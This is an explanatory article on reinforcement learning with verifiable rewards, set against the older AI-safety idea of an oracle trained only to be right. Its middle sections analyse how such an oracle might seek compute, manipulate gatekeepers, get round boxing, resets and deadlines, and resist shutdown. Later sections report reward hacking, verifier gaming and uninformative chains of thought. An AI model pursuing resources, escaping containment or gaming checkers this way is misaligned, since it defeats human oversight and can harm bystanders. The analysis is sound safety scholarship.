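# Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers and the classical oracle reward

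## What are an oracle AI and training on verifiable answers?

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system designed only to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), where they defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering. Bostrom coined the name, according to the *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate.

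The proposal concerned machines far more intelligent than people. Nobody knew how to give such a machine aims that would make it safe to leave free to act. An oracle seemed to avoid this problem because it cannot itself move money or run a laboratory. A person reads each answer and decides what to do about it. Its makers can also physically cut it off from networks and machinery. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than a comparable system free to act, but not completely safe, since a clever enough answer can manipulate its reader. The LessWrong entry builds on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, to add the worry that more computing power could be useful to a system with the goal of correct beliefs.

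The obvious way to train an oracle is with an *oracle reward*, which depends only on whether the oracle's answer is correct. In the older debate, this reward appeared mostly in thought experiments. Developers of language models now use a similar reward in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the model's answer to a problem, typically in mathematics or code, and training makes the answers that pass more likely.

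### Policy, reward, episode

Reinforcement learning uses scored attempts to train a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The *reward* is the score, a single number, and an *episode* is one attempt at one task, from the question to the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to a language model. The situation is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The policy is the language model itself, whose weights, or adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities. In the standard case the reward is given once, for the finished text, so an episode consists of one question, one response and one reward. This makes it one of the simpler problems in reinforcement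 learning, even though a response may be thousands of tokens long.

The response usually contains more than the answer. Before its final answer, a reasoning model writes text to itself, called a *chain of thought*. Some models also make *tool calls*, in which they run code, search the web or operate another program. The tool's output is added to the text from which the model continues. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes this kind of training for a model with fewer than a billion weights, which learns to answer general-knowledge questions using a search tool.

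### One problem, eight attempts

A training question might be "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. Training starts with a model that can already read and write, which answers the question eight times. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the eight attempts differ. Each contains a chain of thought and a final number.

A *checker*, the program or model that decides whether an answer earns the reward, then scores each attempt. Here it is a few lines of code that extract the final number and give a reward of 1 if it is 408 and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight attempts end in 408. In one, the model multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340 and 17 by 4 to get 68, then adds the two. In the other, it gets 350 and 58 for these products, and the two errors cancel. Both attempts earn 1 because the checker checks only the final number. The remaining six end in wrong numbers,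 such as 398 and 418, and earn 0.

The group's average reward is therefore 0.25. An update to the weights makes the two attempts above the average more likely by raising the probability of their tokens, including the two slips, and makes the six below it less likely. Training repeats this process with new questions many thousands of times. Slips rarely cancel, so over many problems training should favor sound working, even though the reward does not directly depend on it.

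Without refinements, the goal of all this is to maximise the expected score from the checker, which *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) writes as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here *x* is a question from the training set *D*, *y* is a response, π with the subscript θ is the policy with weights θ, and *r* is the checker's score. When the score is always 1 or 0, the expected score is the probability that the model's answer passes, averaged over the training questions.

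How hard should each attempt push on the weights? A common answer is the *group-relative advantage*, which comes from an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, introduced it. For *G* attempts at one question with rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

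In the example the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Every token of an attempt carries the same advantage. Other results for a group of eight give these values:

| Correct out of 8 | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
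| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard question and strongly discourages a lone failure on an easy one. When all eight attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from the group. The formula would then divide zero by zero, but in practice a small constant in the denominator makes the result zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in checkers, notes that such groups are common and that one variant of the algorithm filters them out.

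Pass-or-fail training therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Clay and colleagues tested this with a deliberately trivial task, in which a model earned the reward for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the same pattern appeared when the researchers first fine-tuned models to make the line more or less likely. The limit comes from the all-or-nothing reward, since models rewarded for partial progress could learn behaviour that they almost never showed at the start.

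GRPO also discourages large changes to the policy in two ways. It compares the probability of an attempt under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated it, and caps the gain from moving the two apart. It also penalizes the distance between the policy and a reference copy of the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides each attempt's contribution by its length, but some later versions drop this step. Older methods train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which roughly halves the memory and computation according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*.

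Gupta and Joshi sort checkers by what they compare a response with. Some match the final answer against a reference, as in the comparison with 408. Others run the response, for example by putting a program through a set of tests or a formal proof through a proof-checking program. A third kind uses a language model to judge whether the response agrees with the reference. All of them make mistakes. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi write that "a verifier is not an oracle", using *oracle* in its other sense of an infallible source.

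### What the reward replaces

Pretraining, which gives a language model most of its knowledge, trains it to predict the next token of existing text, whether or not that text is true. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training raises the score that the reward model gives. RLVR works the same way but replaces the reward model with the checker. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) credits RLHF with better instruction following, safety and general usefulness, and RLVR with better reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for using RLVR to train the language model Mellum 2. Every question in the training data could be checked automatically, so the developers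 didn't have to train a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal. Developers combine these methods, and a single model may go through all of them in turn.

### From DeepSeekMath to 2026

Researchers were rewarding models for checked answers in mathematics before this kind of training had its name. GRPO also predates the name. It began in February 2024 and at first took its scores from a learned reward model. Training with GRPO, using 64 attempts per question, raised the score of the 7-billion-weight model in *DeepSeekMath* from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

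This kind of training drew public attention when OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and that accuracy kept rising both with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the company's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. The announcement does not describe the reward.

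*Tulu 3*, a training recipe published openly in November 2024, introduced the name RLVR. Its checker gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, over roughly 30,000 questions and instructions, and training uses the older algorithm with the second network. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-weight model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-weight model did not improve on GSM8K. On GSM8K, using the checker's result alone as the reward worked better than adding a reward model's score to it.

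In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reported a much larger effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without worked solutions to imitate. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to setting out the reasoning and answer in the required format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. The developers avoided learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such rewards during large-scale training.

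R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages within one chain of thought. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, which is the best-known product of RLVR, therefore had further training stages that used examples of readable reasoning and rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correctness. The developers used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what its designers intended.

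By 2026 the method is standard. Gupta and Joshi write that it underpins most open reasoning models, and Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, call it the dominant paradigm for scaling up reasoning. The evidence is less direct for the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's flagship model in September, confirms that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and can produce a long chain of thought before they respond, but it does not specify the reward. It lists changes to grading during reinforcement learning among the improvements in alignment, which suggests that the reward covers more than correct answers. Helff and colleagues class OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 family as RLVR-trained, which is reasonable, but their classification comes from outside the company.

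Researchers have also extended the method beyond questions with short answers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, describes reinforcement learning over many successive steps for research and coding agents. It finds that these agents are often limited more by the difficulty of verifying what they did than by their ability. Such agents already differ considerably from an oracle, because they take actions to reach their answers.

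Training on verifiable answers keeps only the form of the oracle's reward. The model is rewarded for getting the answer right, or for getting an answer past the checker. Helff and colleagues have found models that get answers past the checker without getting them right, in puzzles where the task was to find a general rule but the checker also accepted a bare list of the cases. The writers on oracles were concerned with what a highly capable system might do to be right more often. Do their warnings apply again when models are rewarded for checked correctness?

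## Why was an oracle rewarded for right answers expected to seek resources?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, disputed a common claim among people who suggested building an oracle, that it wouldn't need any goals because it would only answer questions. He argued that to answer a hard question, the system has to plan what to find out, choose how to tackle the problem, and pick one answer from a vast number of possible ones. Someone who looks at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel any desire at work, but the answer depends on earlier goal-directed actions, such as buying the watch and learning as a baby to turn their head. In a machine built for much harder questions, Yudkowsky expected the goal of answering to give rise to subgoals, such as improving its own code and acquiring the information it needed.

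Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom made the worry more concrete in their 2012 paper on oracles. They feared that an oracle might take control of real-world resources to build a better version of itself. They returned to this danger when they discussed resetting an oracle between questions, where they said that an oracle judged by a naive measure of accuracy might seek wealth or control to gain extra computing power.

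Bostrom (2012) gave the general theory in *The Superintelligent Will*. An *instrumental goal* is something that an agent seeks because it helps to reach another goal. According to Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He expected many kinds of agent to want better reasoning and more information, because both improve decisions. He also expected many to want resources, since extra computing power lets a mind run faster and for longer. Even an agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

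An agent computing pi always has another digit to find, but an oracle with one question can do no better than answer it correctly. Bostrom considered whether the reasoning still works for a goal that can be fully achieved, in a footnote about an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might have miscounted, or one of them might not meet the specification, so it uses spare resources to check. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but as long as no other action would add more, an agent that maximises expected utility keeps checking and keeps acquiring resources for further checks. An oracle could do the same to check its answer.

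### Five premises and an example

Put together, these texts contain an argument with five premises:

1. The oracle chooses whatever action gives it the highest expected reward.
2. More computing power or information would raise its chance of being right.
3. No cost to the oracle outweighs that gain.
4. The oracle has some way of getting the resources.
5. It cares about reward beyond the question in front of it.

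If all five hold, the oracle will try to get more computing power or information. An oracle with no deadline doesn't need to care about later questions, because it can gather resources before answering the present one, as the paperclip agent does for its single task.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The oracle has an answer and is 99% confident in it, so its expected reward is 0.99. By taking over a second computer to check its work, it could become 99.9% confident. The gain is 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009, and any action that achieves it at a cost of less than 0.009 of reward is worth taking. Further rounds of checking bring less and less:

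| Confidence before | Confidence after | Gain | Worth it at a cost of 0.0005? | Worth it at no cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | No | Yes |

The oracle never stops checking its answer unless each round carries a penalty, and even a tiny fixed penalty makes it stop soon. The reward for being right is the same either way, so the penalty alone determines whether the oracle double-checks its answer or turns a continent into machinery for checking it.

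Taking over the second computer may also be risky, because people might notice the attempt and switch the oracle off before it answers. If the oracle is 99% confident and could reach 99.9%, the attempt is worth making only if the chance of being switched off is below about 0.9%, since 0.99/0.999 is about 0.991. An oracle that is only 50% confident, and could reach 99.9%, should accept a risk of almost 50%. The incentive is therefore far stronger on questions that the oracle can't yet answer than in Bostrom's paperclip example, where the agent is already nearly certain and the problem can look like obsessive checking.

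### Tools and agents

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be either a tool that isn't like an agent at all or a rational agent that can act only by answering, according to *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. The argument that an oracle would seek resources applies to the agent. It doesn't apply to a pocket calculator, which is the book's example of a superhuman oracle for arithmetic and doesn't seek anything.

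Yudkowsky's reply to people who wanted an oracle without goals closes only part of this gap. A powerful oracle must surely direct its own thinking, as he argued, but that means comparing lines of reasoning, while seizing a data centre means comparing plans for the outside world. A system might do one without the other. A route planner looking for the fastest way across a city compares only routes on its map, so lobbying the council for a new road is never among its options. It's harder to be confident that a system with broad knowledge of the world would be limited in this way. If it can answer the question "How could someone get more computing power?", it already has the knowledge to plan for getting more, although it would still need to use that knowledge on its own behalf.

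Training on right answers doesn't settle the matter either. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes what training rewards from what the trained system works towards, which may be something else or nothing in particular. Armstrong raised a similar doubt about reinforcement learning in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the paper with Sandberg and Bostrom. He wrote that an oracle's makers couldn't be sure how it had internalised what they taught it, particularly once it left training and took on a new role.

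### When more information is worth having

In formal models, as Bostrom notes, the value of information is the expected result of the best decision made with it minus that of the best decision made without it. For an oracle, the best decision is to give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose an oracle assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two candidate answers. Without help, it gives the likelier one, and its expected reward is 0.6. A source that is always right would raise this to 1, so consulting it is worth 0.4. A source that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.2, because the oracle should adopt whichever answer the source gives. A source that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even when it gives the less likely answer, the odds still favour the other one by 27 to 22, and the oracle would answer as before.

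Information never has negative value in this model, but it often has no value. Bostrom writes that an agent has no general reason to seek forms of cognitive enhancement that are useless to it, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. Extra computing power is also often useless. An oracle can check that 17 × 24 is 408 by multiplying again, and no amount of hardware will help it predict tomorrow's toss of a fair coin. The premise is most plausible for questions that have an answer but take enormous work to settle, such as an unproved conjecture in mathematics, and for forecasts that depend on facts somebody else already has.

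### The price of being surer

In nearly everything he wrote on the subject, Bostrom added conditions about what an agent would have to spend or give up. The paperclip agent goes on acquiring resources only if doing so has "no relevant cost". Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and space to store, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Acquiring resources may often not be worth the effort for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, and the same may be true of agents with equally powerful rivals. He drew his most dramatic conclusion, a sphere of machinery expanding through space, for a superintelligence with self-copying probes and no serious rivals, which is in a very different position from an oracle in a sealed room.

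The oracle reward nevertheless gives the oracle unusually few reasons to avoid an action, because only a lower expected reward counts against it. The electricity bill doesn't lower the expected reward unless somebody cuts off the power before the oracle has answered, and harm to bystanders doesn't lower it either.

In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved theorems about this kind of indifference, which Thorstad restates. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's state. In some regions the agent can get back everything it invests and sometimes more, which is known in the model as a cheap lunch. If the agent is indifferent to such a region, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than any strategy that extracts nothing from the region, then every optimal strategy extracts resources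 there. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds when the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and compares it to his own lack of concern for the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. He also objects that the weight on each region is an input to the model, so designers could give a large weight to the region where people live. This objection is weaker than usual against the argument about oracles, because a system whose only goal was the oracle reward would be indifferent to everything except being right. However, even a slight concern for people could change its behaviour. At 99% confidence, it can gain at most 0.01 on the question in front of it, and if it also cared about people by more than that, it would leave their computers alone.

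Designers might try to add the missing concern to the reward. Thorstad suggests, among other options, multiplying the value of each action by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. If this probability is 0.9 for taking over a data centre and practically 1 for simply answering, the takeover is worth 0.999 × 0.9, or about 0.90, and answering is worth 0.99, so the oracle answers. But the reward no longer depends on correctness alone, and the scheme's success depends on how accurately people's judgments are estimated.

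A cruder idea is to give the oracle an infinite penalty for affecting the world in any way except through its answers. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a spinning hard drive has a slight gravitational effect on objects outside the room. Every option then carries the same infinite penalty, so the oracle can't use it to choose between them. He admitted that this was a silly version of the proposal, but said he had heard people make it. A finite penalty avoids this problem, but someone still has to specify which effects count.

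### Getting hold of the resources

A sealed oracle can't rent a server itself, so it could get one only by persuading a person. Armstrong called social engineering the oracle's most dangerous tool. He cited games in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and other people played gatekeepers, who would win $10 if they kept him in. Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of the five games. This is weak evidence about machines, since both sides were human and the stakes were small, but it suggests that a gatekeeper's firm intention to refuse isn't a reliable safeguard.

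Physical barriers are better understood. Armstrong suggested a concrete bunker and a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. He preferred simple precautions to clever ones. An oracle might hack an advanced lock, but it has no limbs to break down a wall. Limiting it to very short answers would also give it less opportunity to persuade people.

An oracle can still gain resources by giving answers that people are glad to have. If its owners ask how to improve it, the honest answer may well be to buy more processors. Armstrong also considered that an oracle could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off. So the more useful an oracle is, the harder it is to argue that it cannot get resources.

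Armstrong discussed testing an oracle by leaving extra resources, or the answer to the question, in a place it is forbidden to enter, and waiting to see whether it takes them. He thought this test important during early development but nearly useless later, because a superintelligent oracle would recognise such an obvious trap.

### Resets and deadlines

The second computer brings a gain of 0.009 on the one question considered so far. If the oracle kept the computer and gained as much on each of the next thousand questions, it would gain 9 in total. An oracle that cared about all these questions equally would give up almost nine right answers to get the computer.

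The usual way to limit such long-range planning is to discount the future. If each question counts γ times as much as the one before it, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, a permanent gain of 0.009 per question is worth

$$0.009 \times (1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.009}{1-\gamma}$$

This is 0.018 when γ is 0.5, 0.9 when it is 0.99, and 9 when it is 0.999. Armstrong therefore proposed a high discount rate (a low γ) to keep an oracle from planning too far ahead. But Bostrom noted that discounting shrinks the present value of future sacrifices as well as future gains, so an expansion that will be worthwhile when the time comes remains part of the plan. Discounting works best against plans that require a sacrifice now for a benefit much later.

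Resetting the oracle to its original state after every answer is a blunter measure. It erases whatever the oracle has learned or planned in the meantime, and according to Armstrong it prevents certain kinds of long-term plan from emerging. If the oracle cares only about the question it is now answering, it gains nothing from computing power that arrives afterwards. But if its goal is that questions get right answers, regardless of which copy gives them, a reset leaves that goal in place. The oracle could still help its successor by recommending in today's answer that the reader invest in a larger machine.

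A reset also does not prevent the oracle from gathering resources before it answers, but a deadline helps. Armstrong suggested rules that would require an oracle to answer within a certain time and use only specified resources. He thought its makers would first have to solve the harder problem of defining space and time for a machine that might redefine its own clock. A timer that cuts the power avoids this problem because it works whatever the oracle believes about time. With ten seconds to answer, the oracle would gain nothing by buying processors, because they would arrive too late. It may still be able to borrow idle processors on the same network. If it thought a thousand times faster than a person, as in Armstrong's illustration, it would have the equivalent of nearly three hours to find them.

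A softer deadline reduces the reward for each minute the oracle takes. If the reduction is 0.001 per minute, the oracle will spend at most nine minutes to gain 0.009. A deadline and a reset therefore serve different purposes, and an oracle with both has little use for resources that take long to acquire, provided that it cares only about the present question. However, it may give worse answers to the hard questions people wanted an oracle for.

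A further danger arises if the reward adds up over all questions, because the oracle can then get more reward by being asked more of them. Yudkowsky imagined a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get quick, easy answers. In this scenario the oracle no longer tries to answer difficult questions correctly, and takes over the world to get more easy ones.

### Instrumental convergence and its critics

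Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims: that certain things, such as money, would make it easier to reach many different goals, and that many intelligent agents would actually pursue them. Thorstad has uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Even the second claim is too weak to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. That argument requires it to be likely that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would be permanently catastrophic for people if they succeeded.

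The bank example doesn't transfer neatly to an oracle. Thorstad is held back by having several goals, but an oracle that cared only about correctness would have nothing to weigh against the gain. His point about degree still applies. The five premises imply that the oracle will seek some resources, and the amount depends on the drawbacks. An oracle that is already 99% confident, with one question to answer and a real risk of being stopped, might seek none. An oracle facing a long series of hard questions, with nothing in its reward to count against expansion, might seek a great deal.

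Some researchers have tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. The best-known result is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They study an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from then on:

$$\mathrm{Power}_c(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim c}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

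The average runs over possible reward functions *R*, weighted by the probabilities *c*. *V*\* is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and γ is again the discount factor. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for *s* itself, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that, in a precise sense, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer under most ways of reassigning the rewards among the states.

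In a small example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to a single permanent state, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever gives the most reward. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states at random, the highest falls on shutdown in a quarter of cases and somewhere in the room in three quarters, so a patient agent usually has reason to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but don't prove it.

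Thorstad answers with a thought experiment in which he replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland and can do nothing there but count sheep. With ten such states in the small example, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. If this kind of counting predicts behaviour, designers can make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep in ten ways is hardly different from being shut down, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument fails for the same reason.

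Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on those it might have had. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling the values of these outcomes would favour a crime, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one. The objection is particularly apt for an oracle, because its makers choose its reward, and a theorem about most reward functions has little bearing on one that has already been specified. If the oracle is asked a single question and doesn't care about later ones, it has no reason to resist shutdown after answering, though it does beforehand, because it would lose an expected reward of 0.99.

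The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, found that very few instrumental goals converge if one assumes little about how an agent was designed. Such an agent will tend to keep its options open, preserve its current goals, and leave less of the future to chance. An oracle can leave less to chance by checking its answer once more. Predicting that it would go as far as seizing a data centre requires knowing what it values, what it can reach and what it stands to lose.

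Thorstad argues less convincingly that advanced systems would understand morality too well to go badly wrong. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o to give acceptable replies, and what a model writes about an imaginary case is poor evidence of what a system trained for correctness would do with real access to computers. Thorstad's criticism of the theorems doesn't depend on this example, so anyone who expects an oracle to seize resources still has to explain why training would produce a system whose only goal is to be right.

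## How close is the verifiable reward to the oracle's reward?

Training on verifiable answers comes closer than other common methods to training a system only to be right. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom already imagined something like it in 2012. They considered training an oracle with feedback on its answers to test questions, and advised asking it questions whose answers people could check independently. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, then put such a reward into a formula. In their main design, an automated system compares the oracle's answer with what actually happened and computes the score. A checker does this job in RLVR, but the two rewards differ in several respects:

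| Feature | Oracle reward | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|
| What earns it | A true answer | An answer that passes the checker |
| Who knows the answer beforehand | Often nobody | Usually the designers, or they have a test for it |
| How the system reached the answer | Makes no difference | Makes no difference |
| Cost of effort | None unless designers add one | None unless designers add one, up to a length limit |
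| When it applies | Whenever the oracle answers | Only in training |
| Other rewards | None | Often style, format, helpfulness and safety |
| Assumed or actual result | A perfect maximiser | Whatever a finite training run produces |

### Correctness, method and effort

Neither reward depends on anybody's approval. A model trained on people's preferences can score better by flattering them, but a checker that compares the answer to 17 × 24 with 408 ignores what people would prefer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) maps what influences what in several designs for question-answering systems. In the simplest design, the system's answer has no effect on which answer is correct. The paper's example is theorem proving, where a program can check a proposed proof. A system that predicts share prices is different, because traders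 may act on the prediction and so change the outcome that decides the reward. On an ordinary mathematics problem, a model can't get a higher reward by persuading people, which removes one of the main ways the oracle in the old argument could gain resources.

Both rewards also ignore how the system reached its answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI put no constraints on the content of R1-Zero's reasoning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

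In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's reasoning contributes to its answer after training on outcome rewards. They trained small open models on 40 kinds of puzzle, then cut each chain of thought short at successive points and made the model answer early. If the final answer was already likely near the start, the rest of the reasoning contributed little to it. In the main experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 18 tasks, cutting it short made almost no difference by the end of training. They also tested whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question, and this became harder on 17 tasks. Where the reasoning scored poorly on both measures, training the model to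 answer directly worked about as well. The reasoning reliably became more important and more complete only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

So a correct answer under this reward is weak evidence that the written reasoning produced it, and anyone trying to supervise an oracle by reading its reasoning would face the same problem. But when Yu and colleagues added their two measures to the reward, the reasoning improved without reducing accuracy.

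Neither reward penalizes effort unless designers add a penalty. In R1-Zero's training, a correct response of 30,000 tokens earned the same reward as one of 300. The developers imposed a limit, 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later, which resembles the deadline that Armstrong proposed for an oracle. Such a limit stops the model from writing forever but doesn't reward it for finishing sooner. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may also want the reward to take into account the length of the reasoning or the answer, which would let them penalize effort.

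RLVR usually rewards each response separately. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered this crucial for one of their designs, an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. If its reward covered many questions, the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. Single-question training at least gives the model no explicit reward for such a series.

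### Questions with known answers

An oracle's reward is hard to compute because people wanted the oracle for questions that nobody could answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the automated system wait until the answer becomes known. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment. Everitt and colleagues give the harder example of advice on how to have a healthy climate in 100 years, which would take a century to check. Developers who use RLVR avoid the wait by choosing questions whose answers they already have or can check with a test.

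People who train a model on questions with known answers then use it on questions whose answers they don't have. How useful the model is depends on whether what it learned in training carries over to those questions, which the reward can't measure. The most valuable information during training is sometimes the answer key, which doesn't exist for a question nobody has answered.

The kind of score matters too. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a *proper scoring rule*, under which the oracle's best policy is to report its honest expectation. A common one is

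$$R = -(F - o)^2$$

where *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. Suppose a share price will be 100 with a probability of 60% and 200 with a probability of 40%. The answer with the best expected score is 140, although the oracle knows that this exact figure will be wrong. With a checker that demands an exact match, the best answer is 100. If *F* is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the squared error rewards the oracle most for stating the event's probability. A pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for doubt: a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6, and "I don't know" earns nothing.

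After training, the developers freeze the weights, and in ordinary use the model answers without receiving any reward. Everitt and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction" in such cases. They still expect the system to act as if it were maximising its training reward, but they justify this as a way of predicting behaviour, not as a claim about its internals. The old argument needs this assumption because it concerns an oracle that works for reward and could gain from a second computer every time it answers. Since a deployed model gains no reward, whether it would try to acquire the computer depends on how training has shaped it.

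### A number matched to a reference

For a numerical answer, a pass means that the checker found an answer in the response and judged it equivalent to the reference. If the reference is right and the comparison is sound, the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers in mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99, so at most about one accepted answer in a hundred is wrong. Rule-based checkers also reject many correct answers, mostly because of differences in notation or wording. On average, they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and only 35% to 58% in general science.

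Checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Checkers also sometimes reject correct answers because the reference is incomplete or the comparison fails. When researchers collected answers that a checker had marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels, 16.4% were correct. Even when the checker is right that an answer is correct, the working may contain errors that cancel, as the two slips in 17 × 24 did.

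### A program that passes its tests

Passing a set of tests shows that a program gave the expected results on those inputs. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs (2, 5) and (3, 7). A program that always returns the second number passes both tests but fails on (5, 2).

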